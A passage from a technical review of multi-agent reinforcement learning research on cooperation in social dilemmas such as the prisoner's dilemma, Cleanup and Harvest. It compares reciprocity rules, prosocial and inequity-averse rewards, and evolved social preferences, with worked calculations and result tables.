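Peysakhovich and Lerer tried the rule in a game called Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Fish appear young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so cooperating means letting the young ones go. Agents trained selfishly caught every fish, while agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards left young fish for their partner. Other agents switched between these two policies based on the rewards they were receiving. In a tournament against opponents they had never trained with,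 these agents cooperated with cooperators, soon stopped cooperating with defectors and did well with copies of themselves.

Switching too often between cooperation and defection also causes problems. If cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, an agent that keeps switching stays in the middle and gets nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest separate thresholds for stopping and resuming cooperation, so that each period of cooperation or defection lasts long enough to have an effect.

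The rule's main weakness is its sensitivity to luck. In risky Pong, a version of the game designed to expose this, a player who concedes a point loses 20 points with a probability of 10%, instead of always losing 2. The average loss is the same, but after a defector has scored five times, there is still a 59% chance that its partner has lost nothing. The table compares the strategies in fixed-length games, with results for ordinary Pong first and risky Pong second.

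| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 / −0.7 | −18.4 / −23.6 | −12.3 / −12.8 |
| Always selfish | −5.9 / −5.8 | 0 / 0 | −18.4 / −22.6 |
| amTFT | −1.6 / −3.6 | −5.2 / −3.1 | 2.6 / 2.5 |
| Watches its own income | 0 / −0.2 | −4.6 / −12.2 | 3.3 / −5.7 |

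In ordinary Pong, the simpler rule did as well as amTFT. In risky Pong, the simpler rule lost most of its protection, and a partner did better by defecting. The amTFT agent still made cooperation worthwhile for its partner, because it judged the partner's shots by their expected effect instead of waiting for the loss. In both versions, amTFT did less well with a copy of itself, presumably because estimation errors sometimes led two cooperators to punish each other.

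Bad luck can also make a fair partner look unfair. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually gives an uneven split. An agent that watches only its income would blame a partner for an uneven split even if the partner had chosen the die that usually gives an even one. The human subjects also responded strongly to the outcome and less to the choice of die.

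A reciprocating agent responds only to the kind of conduct that its designer chose to measure. If it measures its own reward, it misses harm that never affects that reward. In a Coin Game with a third player, for example, the partner could take the third player's coins and leave the agent's alone. The agent would earn the same reward as it would among cooperators, so it would go on cooperating. An agent that counted its partner's gains would detect these thefts, but it would miss damage that brings the partner no gain.

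### Matching a partner's niceness

In both of these designs, a hand-written rule switches between two finished policies. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, wanted agents that learn during play, reciprocate to varying degrees, and can do so in groups of more than two. They trained ordinary selfish learners, called "innovators", together with "imitators", which receive the game's reward plus a second reward for being as nice as the innovator has recently been.

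The second reward is minus the square of the difference between the two agents' niceness scores. An imitator therefore loses reward for being either nicer or nastier than the innovator, which gives it an incentive to answer selfishness with selfishness even when this gains it nothing in the game. Each score is a weighted sum of the agent's past actions. An action's weight falls by 5% a step, so a theft counts half as much after about 14 steps and hardly at all after 90. This decay makes the imitator forgiving and keeps its response quick enough to affect the innovator within the same episode.

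Eccles and colleagues measured niceness in two ways. The first was a handwritten formula for each game: minus the number of the other player's coins taken in Coins, the amount of waste cleaned up in Cleanup, or the number of other apples near each apple picked in Harvest. The second was a trained "niceness network" that predicts the imitator's future reward twice, once from the innovator's situation alone and once from both its situation and its action. The difference between the two predictions estimates how much the action helped or hurt the imitator.

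The imitator scores its own conduct by feeding its situations and actions into the same network, as if it were the innovator. It never needs to see the innovator's reward, but this method works only if the two players have the same actions, views and payoffs. In the Coin Game, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's view to meet this condition. The network is also unreliable about actions that the innovator rarely takes, so they added a penalty that discourages the imitator from taking them.

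In the Coin Game, as the researchers had hoped, the network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the imitator's coins and an average close to zero to everything else, measured over 100 episodes. It also gave low scores to steps towards those coins. Innovators trained with either kind of imitator took fewer of their partner's coins than selfish pairs did, and total rewards were higher.

They did not reach the nearly perfect cooperation that amTFT had achieved. *The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the work, attributes this to less clear reciprocity. A learner can recognise an abrupt switch from full cooperation to full defection much more easily than a slight drop in how nice an agent is.

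The five-player games had one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, selfish groups did little cleaning, while in groups with imitators the innovator sometimes went to clean the river and several imitators followed. Imitators with a niceness network did nearly as well as those with a formula. In Harvest, all groups at first became better at picking apples and so used them up sooner. Selfish groups did not recover. On average, they picked apples a tenth of the way through an episode, whereas perfectly even picking would have put the average at the halfway point. Groups with imitators recovered and made the apples last longer, and those using the formula recovered faster.

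The result depends largely on having one innovator and four imitators. If four players copy whatever the fifth does, the fifth in effect chooses for the whole group, so even a selfish player in that position has an incentive to clean the river. Eccles and colleagues liken this to leadership. With several selfish learners, each would have less influence over the others, and the incentive to clean would presumably be weaker.

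Two further tests in Cleanup help to distinguish reciprocity from mere copying. In the first, when imitators were only penalised for unusual actions, the group did no better than a selfish one. When they were only rewarded for matching niceness, some runs succeeded and others didn't. In the second test, a separate network learned to predict the agents' behaviour, and the researchers used it to estimate how strongly each agent influenced the others. The innovator's influence on imitators that used the formula was 0.97, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents. For imitators with a niceness network it was 0.35, not much above the selfish figure. An influence score also doesn't show whether an imitator is reciprocating or just following the innovator.

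Eccles and colleagues argue that their method suits complex games better than amTFT does. In Cleanup, total reward is highest when some players clean while others eat, so training on total reward does not yield a single cooperative policy that every player should follow. An agent with only a cooperative and a selfish policy also cannot match a partner that does half its share of the work.

### Reciprocity from one agent's own values

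*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, by Francesco Morri and colleagues, revises the two-policy design so that the agent doesn't need to know its partner's payoffs. The agent sees the situation and both players' actions but only its own reward, and it can learn both policies during play.

Its first component is a model of the partner. A network condenses the history of play into a summary of the partner's behavior. The model predicts how the partner would respond to an action the agent is considering, given this summary and the current situation.

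The second component uses the prediction to estimate what an outcome is worth to the partner. The agent has learned a value Q(mine, yours) for each pair of actions, and it gets the estimate by looking up the same table with the roles reversed. Its cooperative policy maximises its own value plus a multiple of this estimate, while its defecting policy subtracts a multiple instead.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the multiple set at 1, the cooperative policy adds the partner's payoff to its own. If the model predicts that the partner will cooperate, the policy values cooperating at 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting at 5 + 0 = 5. If the model predicts a defection, cooperating is worth 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2, so the policy cooperates either way. The defecting policy subtracts the partner's payoff instead. Against a cooperator, it values cooperating at 0 and defecting at 5.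 Against a defector, it values cooperating at −5 and defecting at 0, so it always defects. It is also harsher than the selfish policy in amTFT, because it counts the partner's loss as a gain.

By itself, the cooperative policy is thus an unconditional cooperator, and the experiments support this. The researchers paired it with a selfish learner trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator scores 4, the learner ended up scoring 3.7 a round and the cooperative agent 0.7.

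The full agent decides whether to cooperate by keeping a running score of how far its partner falls short of cooperation. After each step, it compares the value of the partner's action with the value it would expect from a partner following the agent's own cooperative policy. It adds any shortfall to the score and subtracts any surplus, but never lets the score fall below zero. When the score passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the score and cooperates again.

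Suppose the cooperative policy cooperates 90% of the time and, for simplicity, only the current round counts. When the agent cooperates, it then expects 2.7 from a cooperative partner. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 and the score rises by 2.7. Each round in which the partner cooperates lowers the score by 0.3. With a threshold of 4, the agent doesn't punish a single defection, and the score returns to zero after nine cooperative rounds. It does punish a second defection if four or fewer cooperative rounds separate the two. Unlike the average used by Peysakhovich and Lerer, this score gives a partner no credit for a long record of good behaviour, so a late betrayal counts as much as an early one.

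The researchers tested the full agent against PPO learners in the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and both receive the lower number, except that whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, which drives selfish players down to 2. The table gives the two players' combined reward per round. In the "trained beforehand" column, the reciprocating agent had learned its policies in self-play and no longer changed them. In the next column, it learned them while playing the PPO learner.

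| Game | Two PPO learners | Reciprocator trained beforehand | Reciprocator still learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

The result for the agent that was still learning is more surprising. Two selfish learners that start out unresponsive lead each other to defect, but here one built-in reciprocator was enough to prevent this, even though it began without any trained policies. When the researchers gave one player quite different payoffs, two copies of the always-cooperative version still reached the best combined reward in all three games. Using an agent's own values in place of its partner's is crude, but it seems to suffice when both players rank the outcomes in the same order.

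Results were weaker in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which a player can also zap the other out of action for five rounds. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 attempts when two cooperative copies played each other. Its PPO partner cleaned slightly more than it did with another PPO learner. Combined reward rose from 14 to 16, but the version that never retaliated reached 18. These are averages of five runs with a spread of up to 5 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Even so, retaliation plausibly helps less here, because a zapped player cannot clean.

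The researchers deliberately limited the method to two players. With a single partner, the agent knows who defected and can punish that player. In five-player Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning because one player is free-riding also punishes the three who are not. Extending the method to larger groups would require a separate model of each player and some way to punish one without hurting the rest.

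### What the taught learners learned

The selfish agents in these experiments were not designed to cooperate, but did so because their reciprocating partners made defection unprofitable. Like the learners facing tit-for-tat, they may not have become reciprocators themselves. A PPO learner that has stopped defecting may not respond to a defection at all. The researchers report how often the pairs cooperated and what they earned, but these results don't show whether the selfish agents learned to reciprocate.

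Eccles and colleagues came closest to finding out when they took an innovator that had learned to clean alongside four imitators and put several copies of it in Cleanup without any imitators. As the copies continued learning, cleaning and collective reward soon fell. The copies did not sustain cooperation among themselves by reciprocating, and any habit of cleaning they brought with them lasted only until they learned that it no longer increased their own reward.

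In the comparison groups, pairs of PPO learners ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and Lerer and Peysakhovich found that ordinary self-play failed to produce cooperation in the repeated game. In every successful case, the designers had built in both a way to measure defection and a tendency to respond to it. The experiments are good evidence that reciprocity can work in games far more complex than the prisoner's dilemma and can teach selfish learners to cooperate, but they give no reason to expect reciprocity to arise without being built in.

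## Rewards that include other players' payoffs

Designers can also use reward shaping, which changes the reward an agent trains on but not the learning algorithm. A prosocial agent's reward includes a share of other players' payoffs. Such an agent needs no rule for detecting defection or choosing when to retaliate, so it is less obvious whether it will retaliate at all.

### A weight on the partner's payoff

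Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma and maximises its own payoff plus w times its partner's. If the partner cooperates, cooperating yields 3 + 3w and defecting yields 5, because the partner then gets 0. Cooperating is better when w is above 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating yields 5w and defecting yields 1 + w, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/4.

| Weight w | With a cooperator | With a defector |
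|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defects | Defects |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defects | Cooperates |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

In the middle row, the agent reverses reciprocity by cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4, while defecting against a cooperator raises the agent's payoff by 2 and lowers its partner's by 3. At w = 1/2, both choices are worthwhile for the agent. It is in effect playing Chicken, and two such agents can settle into a pattern where one always exploits the other.

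When the weight on the partner's payoff is above 2/3, the agent cooperates unconditionally. With a partner that always defects, it earns 0 a round and the partner earns 5. More training would not correct this, because the partner's gains count towards the agent's training reward.

In a repeated game, such an agent could still benefit from retaliating if this made its partner cooperate later. But at w = 1, each round of retaliation lowers its training reward from 5 to 2, and each later round of mutual cooperation gives it only 1 more than a round of being exploited. Ignoring discounting, one round of retaliation would have to lead to more than three rounds of cooperation to increase its total reward. A selfish agent has a much stronger motive to retaliate, since it earns more by retaliating than by being exploited even if its partner never changes.

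### When the obstacle is risk

The case for prosocial rewards is stronger in the Stag Hunt, where hunting together is already best for both players and the obstacle is doubt about whether the partner will hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer derived how likely the partner must be to hunt before an agent should hunt too. With payoffs of 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −g for hunting alone, the minimum probability is (1 + g)/(2 + g) for a selfish agent. Adding w times the partner's payoff to the agent's reward divides this probability by 1 + w. The forager's payoff now partly offsets the lone hunter's loss, and foraging becomes less attractive because it may leave the partner to hunt alone.

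One prosocial agent may be enough to get both players hunting. Suppose g is 1 and each agent starts out believing that its partner will hunt with probability 0.6. A selfish agent hunts only if it believes this probability is above 0.67, so two selfish agents both forage, and seeing each other forage lowers their estimates further. An agent with w = 1 needs only 0.33, so it hunts. If each observation moves a player's belief a tenth of the way towards what it saw, the selfish partner's belief passes 0.67 after two rounds and both hunt from then on.

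When g is 4, the same prosocial agent needs 0.42 and its selfish partner needs 0.83. The prosocial agent gives up after four rounds, well before its partner would have joined it.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of learners that started with random policies and played 2,000 rounds. Pairs hunted together more often when one or both agents were prosocial than when both were selfish. A designer who controls only one agent and wants it to earn as much as possible may therefore do better to train it on a reward that includes its partner's payoff.

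The benefit was less consistent in games on a small grid. In one, picking a young plant gave the picker 1 point, while picking a mature one gave each player 2. A single prosocial agent helped because its partner easily learned to wait once the prosocial agent was waiting. One prosocial agent made little difference in another game, where a stag chased the nearest player. That player tended to meet the stag before its partner was close enough to help, so it learned to stay away.

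The effect of a single prosocial agent also depended on which players interacted. When several players each interacted only with a central one, making the central player prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would coordinate. A single prosocial agent had much less influence when all the players interacted with each other. In a game where output depended on the player who made the least effort, groups coordinated poorly even when every player was prosocial.

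The partners in these experiments were always learning, so Peysakhovich and Lerer did not test how a trained prosocial agent treats a partner that always forages. Their formula suggests that the agent's cooperation would be conditional: it should forage once it has learned that its partner never hunts, because the required probability stays above zero however large w is. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same agent would keep cooperating with a defector, because cooperating raises the defector's payoff from 1 to 5, whereas hunting alone does not help a forager. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that selfish play is better when the partner doesn't adapt.

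### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues changed the reward in a different way, using a model of inequity aversion from behavioural economics. An agent loses reward when others are ahead of it and also when it is ahead of them:

reward = own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

Both averages include all the other players, with a zero for anyone who is not ahead (in the first) or not behind (in the second). Hughes and colleagues loosely call the first penalty envy and the second guilt.

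In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 5 − 5β, compared with 3 for cooperating, so guilt makes it prefer to cooperate once β is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating brings 0 − 5α and defecting brings 1, so the agent defects whatever the two weights are. In theory, then, inequity aversion produces conditional cooperation, while a large weight on the partner's payoff does not.

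Simulated worlds complicate the comparison because players earn rewards at different times. An agent that has just eaten an apple would be ahead for one step and level again on the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed rewards. At each step, they multiplied an agent's previous smoothed reward by the discount factor and a second constant, then added the new reward. The agents could see everyone's smoothed reward, which gave them some record of the others' recent rewards.

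Smoothing also gives small weights a large effect. Suppose the smoothing factor is 0.95 and an agent eats an apple while nobody else has any. The agent loses β on the first step, 0.95β on the next and so on, for a total of 20β. The best results came with β at 0.05, which would exactly cancel the apple's value in this example. The best value of α was 5.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. In their versions, a player can also fine another, which takes 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's. The two kinds of inequity aversion worked in different games.

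| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, if most or all agents have it | Small improvement when all five have it |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent |

Envy leads to punishment because an agent can stop being behind by giving up a little reward to fine a player who is ahead. Suppose an envious agent has a smoothed reward of 4 and one of the four others has 10. With α at 5, the gap lowers the agent's reward by 7.5 on every step. A single fine takes the agent down to 3 and the other player to −40, which removes the envy towards that player. In Harvest, the players who get ahead are usually those who are stripping the patches, so they are fined soon after they overharvest. The groups harvested apples more sustainably but lost a large part of the gain to fines.

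Guilt cannot lead to punishment in this way, because fining another player puts the agent further ahead. The agent can only reduce the penalty by taking less or helping others get more. In Cleanup, removing waste reduces it quickly because apples then grow for everyone else. In the successful groups, two of the five agents cleaned a lot. In Harvest, the effect of leaving an apple depends on the exact arrangement of the apples around it, so guilt is a poor guide to what the agent should do.

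When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, most of the benefit disappeared. They conclude that inequity aversion works partly by penalising an agent immediately for conduct whose harm comes much later.

Hughes and colleagues did not test the trained agents with a fixed defector. The nearest substitute is the mixed groups, in which guilty agents learned alongside selfish ones. Hughes and colleagues infer from these groups' poor results that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". But the results could also mean the opposite, because a guilty agent that has fallen behind the free-riders no longer receives a guilt penalty and may stop cleaning. The group's total reward would be low in either case, so telling the two explanations apart would require a record of how much the guilty agents cleaned next to a permanent free-rider.

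The envious agent's behaviour is in effect conditional, because it fines some players and not others. The selfish agents' restraint probably depends on the envious agent's presence, as cleaning depended on the imitators in the experiments by Eccles and colleagues.

Three small games test more directly how these agents treat a player who cannot respond. Two players are in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. In the first game, the left player has all the apples and can send the uneaten ones to the right player. Selfish agents never did this. Guilty agents did it significantly more often, although they could only lose apples by it and the other player had no way to reward or punish them. In the second game, the left player could add apples to the right-hand room without losing any, and guilty agents again pressed the button more often. In the third, the right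 player could destroy the left player's larger supply without gaining anything, and envious agents did so even though the left player had done nothing to them.

That last result suggests that the main weakness of inequity aversion as a form of reciprocity is that the agent responds to what others have, regardless of how they got it. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction and serves five extra years in every outcome. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the conviction serves six years and the other serves one. If only the prisoner with the conviction defects, he serves five years and the other serves three. Defecting narrows the gap from five years to two, so envy gives the disadvantaged prisoner an additional reason to exploit a cooperator.

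Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in Harvest, five of whom earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind whatever they did, so they stopped moving and left the apples to the others. The researchers also tried social value orientation, the method of *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), which penalises an agent for straying from a target ratio between its own reward and other players'. With this method, the low earners selectively zapped the high earners.

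Their remedy compares agents by how well each is doing relative to its own best and worst smoothed reward so far. They also used separate weights for different types of agent and added a way to pass on information about players who are out of sight. With these changes, both types kept harvesting and zapped less. The agents made fewer misdirected attacks, but because every agent in a group learned with the same kind of reward, the experiments did not test how they would respond to a real defector.

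### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both motives into one formula. For two players it is

utility = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ controls how much equality matters. At ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. As ρ falls, the utility depends more on whichever player has less. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to the discounted rewards that followed each action instead of those already received, so an agent that had just cleaned the river got credit for the apples that grew afterwards.

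Pairs of agents trained in Cleanup with *a* set to 0.3 and ρ set to 0.2. To make the game harder, the experiment had the cleaning beam fail half the time. Each method had ten trials of 50,000 episodes. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times in an episode.

| Reward | Trials in which both cleaned | Combined reward per step | Equality (1 is equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
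| Average of both players' rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

With the beam working normally, both agents cleaned in six trials with the combined reward and in three with inequity aversion.

The second row is the most informative, because averaging both rewards amounts to w = 1. In every trial, one agent cleaned and the other ate nearly all the apples. The pair cleaned almost as much as the pair in the first row but earned 42% less. When Wei and colleagues varied altruism and concern for equality separately, more altruism increased total cleaning, while more concern for equality mainly affected how evenly the agents shared it.

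In Harvest, with ρ at 0.6, agents trained on the combined reward earned 0.72 a step, compared with 0.58 for those trained on the average reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. These figures come from a single random seed, so they are much weaker evidence. Most of the gain seemed to come from altruism. In groups of five, changing ρ made no clear difference until it reached −10, and even then the apples ran short.

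Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, found a similar contrast in seven-player Cleanup when they summed the logarithms of the players' expected returns instead of the returns themselves. Going from one apple to two then counts as much as going from ten to twenty, so the reward favours helping whoever has least. Groups trained on the plain sum levelled off at around 40 apples an episode, and only two of the seven agents harvested. Groups trained on the sum of logarithms reached about 120 and shared them fairly evenly.

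The researchers think the plain sum failed because it is hard to learn from, since an agent receives reward for other players' apples whether or not it helped. Even with logarithms, a weight of 0.7 on other players' payoffs worked better than full weight. However, training lasted only 300,000 steps in total, and the plain sum might have done better with more.

Neither group of researchers tested its agents with a defector, but their formulas can be used to make predictions for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell below gives the value of cooperating, then the value of defecting. The last row adds 1 to each payoff because logarithms are defined only for positive numbers.

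| Reward | With a cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff plus partner's | 6 / 5 | 5 / 2 |
| Own payoff with guilt, β = 0.5 | 3 / 2.5 | 0 / 1 |
| Wei and colleagues, Cleanup settings | 3 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 1 |
| Wei and colleagues, Harvest settings | 3 / 0.67 | 2.76 / 1 |
| Xu and colleagues, weight 0.5 | 2.08 / 1.79 | 0.90 / 1.04 |

All five rewards favour cooperating with a cooperator, but three of them favour defecting against a defector. The difference comes from concern for equality, because an exploited agent receives so little that its partner's gain no longer makes up for the loss. Against a defector, the settings that Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup favour one action by a small margin, and their Harvest settings favour the other. Two agents trained with the same formula could therefore differ in whether their cooperation is conditional, and self-play would not reveal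 this.

The table shows only which action the reward favours once the agent knows what its partner will do, and a trained network may never have learned to recognise a defector. Wei and colleagues report that their agents tended not to punish free-riders, having learned early in training that fines mostly made everyone worse off.

### Who does the work

A recurring problem with these rewards is that agents share the work unequally. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) compared several such rewards in Cleanup, Harvest and Escape Room, a game in which some players have to give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. They found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing.

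Their agents could not see what others earned. Each one learned to predict its own rewards and used the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw them do. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, although apples are about to grow for it too, so some versions also estimated future rewards. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents relying on such estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards had the highest total, but one agent received nearly all the extra.

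Mohamed and colleagues then gave the agents a record of everyone's estimated earnings across episodes and put less weight on the gains of any agent that had been ahead. In Escape Room, the agents began to share the role that lowers an agent's own payoff instead of leaving it to the same agents each time. Like reciprocity, this makes an agent's treatment of others depend on the past, but it responds to past income rather than past conduct. The researchers' experiments included limited views and differing private valuations, but no committed defector.

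### Trained cooperators among defectors

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) mixed trained cooperators with defectors. They first measured how much weight agents must place on others' rewards for a group to cooperate. To do this, they trained seven agents to play selfishly, then continued training while gradually increasing the share of reward that each agent passed on to the rest.

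In Commons Harvest, the *Melting Pot* version of Harvest, the group's combined reward averaged 208 when each other player's reward counted a fifth as much as the agent's own, 295 at a third, and 540 at two fifths. Higher weights did not improve it further. In Cleanup, the agents needed a weight of about a half to cooperate. Learners that had not first settled into selfish play with each other could learn to cooperate with somewhat less.

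A third game, in which players eat different kinds of mushroom, turned out not to be a dilemma. Mushrooms that benefit everyone grow back as the same kind, so eating them also increases a selfish player's own reward in the long run, and sharing rewards made the group slightly worse off.

Willis and colleagues then took a set of agents trained at the measured weight and a set trained selfishly, and ran 225 episodes with every possible mix of the two. In Commons Harvest, each additional cooperator raised the group's total. But a player earned more as a defector than as a cooperator, however many of the others were cooperating. This suggests that the cooperators did not retaliate effectively, since effective retaliation should have removed the defectors' advantage at least when most of the group were cooperators.

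This is good evidence that the agents did not protect their cooperation from defectors, although their networks had a memory that could have supported some response. It is weaker evidence that they cooperated unconditionally, because Willis and colleagues measured what each type of agent earned. The cooperators may have harvested less carefully around defectors without making defection unprofitable.

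In Cleanup, one agent trained with shared rewards became a full-time cleaner and ate no apples. Willis and colleagues intend the sharing to be a real agreement in which the others give the cleaner part of what they collect. If the sharing exists only in the training reward, the cleaner ends each episode with nothing, like the agent with w above 2/3 that meets a pure defector. Even with a real agreement, a stranger outside it could eat the apples and give the cleaner nothing.

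## Social preferences that are evolved or drawn at random

In the experiments with altered rewards, researchers chose how much an agent's reward should depend on other players' payoffs, and the best choice differed between games. For example, guilt helped most in Cleanup and envy helped most in Harvest. Other researchers have let this dependence evolve, drawn it at random or let the agents choose it. If selection keeps a reward that values other players' payoffs, something in the set-up must have given agents with that reward an advantage. Experimenters can then remove that feature and see whether selection still keeps the reward.

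### Evolving the reward

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), agents learned to play Cleanup or Harvest in groups of five by ordinary reinforcement learning. A slower evolutionary process changed the reward they learned from.

Each of the 50 agents in the population had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a much smaller reward network. The reward network took running totals of each player's recent earnings and produced an internal reward that was added to the agent's own payoff. Depending on its weights, the reward network could reward an agent when others did well, penalise it for being ahead or behind, or give no weight to the others' earnings.

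Evolution selected agents by the apples they collected minus losses from fines, excluding their internal reward. Successful agents replaced unsuccessful ones and passed on both what they had learned and their reward network, with occasional small random changes. A generous reward network could therefore spread only if the behaviour it produced brought the agent more apples.

| Who played together | Reward network | Group's total reward |
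|---|---|---|
| Random agents | None | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random agents | One for each agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Similarly cooperative agents | None | No better than random agents without one |
| Similarly cooperative agents | One for each agent | Very high in both games |
| Random agents | One shared by all five | As high as in the row above |

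Random matching does not sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors earn 1 + x more at every value of x, so selection removes any reward network that makes an agent cooperate.

If each player meets its own type with probability *a* and a random player otherwise, cooperators earn more than defectors when 2a > (1 − a)(1 + x), where *x* is the share of cooperators. A few cooperators can spread among defectors when *a* is above 1/3, and when *a* is above 1/2 they earn more whatever their share of the population.

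Wang and colleagues produced this kind of matching by ranking agents on their recent cooperativeness and grouping those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, the measure was how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it was how far the agent's score fell below the group's average, so an agent that was bad at collecting apples would also look cooperative.

This matching probably had no effect without reward networks because agents learn from the rewards within an episode. An agent that stops cleaning gets more apples immediately, but it gets less cooperative partners in the next episode, too late to affect what it learns. Selection works across episodes, so it can favor agents that keep cleaning and get better partners, but it has to act on a trait that learning won't undo. The reward network provides that trait by making cleaning rewarding at the time.

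Evolution selected a reward that values other players' outcomes because agents that cleaned were matched with others that cleaned. This matching penalized defectors, as retaliation does in tit-for-tat, by depriving them of cooperative partners. The agents could therefore have avoided exploitation even if they cooperated unconditionally.

In the experiment in the last row of the table, cooperation evolved without any such matching. Wang and colleagues kept separate populations of policies and reward networks, and in each episode gave five different policies the same reward network. They selected policies by their own payoffs but reward networks by the group's total payoff. Generous and selfish networks therefore never competed within a group. In a prisoner's dilemma, this would mean that two players with a cooperative network earn 6 in total, two with a selfish network earn 2, and a selfish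 player never gets to earn 5 against a cooperative one.

The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two internal units had almost no effect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units had large effects in opposite directions. They suggest that agents there needed a more complex reward to keep others from taking too many apples, so "altruism" describes the Cleanup result better than the Harvest one.

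If matching became random, the agents would probably keep cooperating for a while, because their reward networks would not change at once. Selection should then gradually remove the generous networks, because agents with them would earn less than defectors. The shared network would have the same problem if players with different networks began to meet. Wang and colleagues did not try either change, or add selfish agents to an evolved group. The closest evidence is the second row of the table, but those populations had not evolved generous networks before random matching began.

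Wang and colleagues also assumed that agents know each other's rewards. That knowledge may not be essential, since Mohamed and colleagues trained agents that cooperated using only estimates of those rewards.

### Populations with mixed preferences

A designer can also draw preferences at random and leave them fixed. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, Kevin McKee and colleagues did this with social value orientation, an angle that represents an agent's target ratio between its own reward and the others' average. An agent at 0° aims to get all the reward itself, one at 45° aims for equal shares, and one at 90° aims for the others to get all of it.

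The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. In 12 populations for each game, all agents had the same angle. In another 80, the angles varied around an average. The table gives the total reward, followed by equality on a scale where 1 means equal shares.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
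|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 / 0.90 | −10 / 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 / 0.97 | 1 / 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 / 0.95 | 6 / 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 / 0.76 | 1,939 / 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 / 0.29 | 564 / 0.41 |

The uniform altruists in the last row earned a high total reward but divided it very unequally. Each agent's internal reward was highest when the others got everything, an outcome that all the agents could not reach at once. Most agents therefore worked for the group, while a few specialised in eating the apples. The researchers note that agents that specialise in the group's work keep doing it even when the group's membership changes radically between episodes, which makes them look like unconditional cooperators.

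Mixed populations had a higher median reward than uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but the two kinds of population also differed in their average angle. Two thirds of the uniform populations were at 0° or 45°, where hardly any agents earned anything in Cleanup. At 45°, the only average that both kinds shared, mixing the angles made little difference. There was no uniform population at 75°, so the success of the mixed populations there could be due to diversity or to agents being slightly less than fully altruistic.

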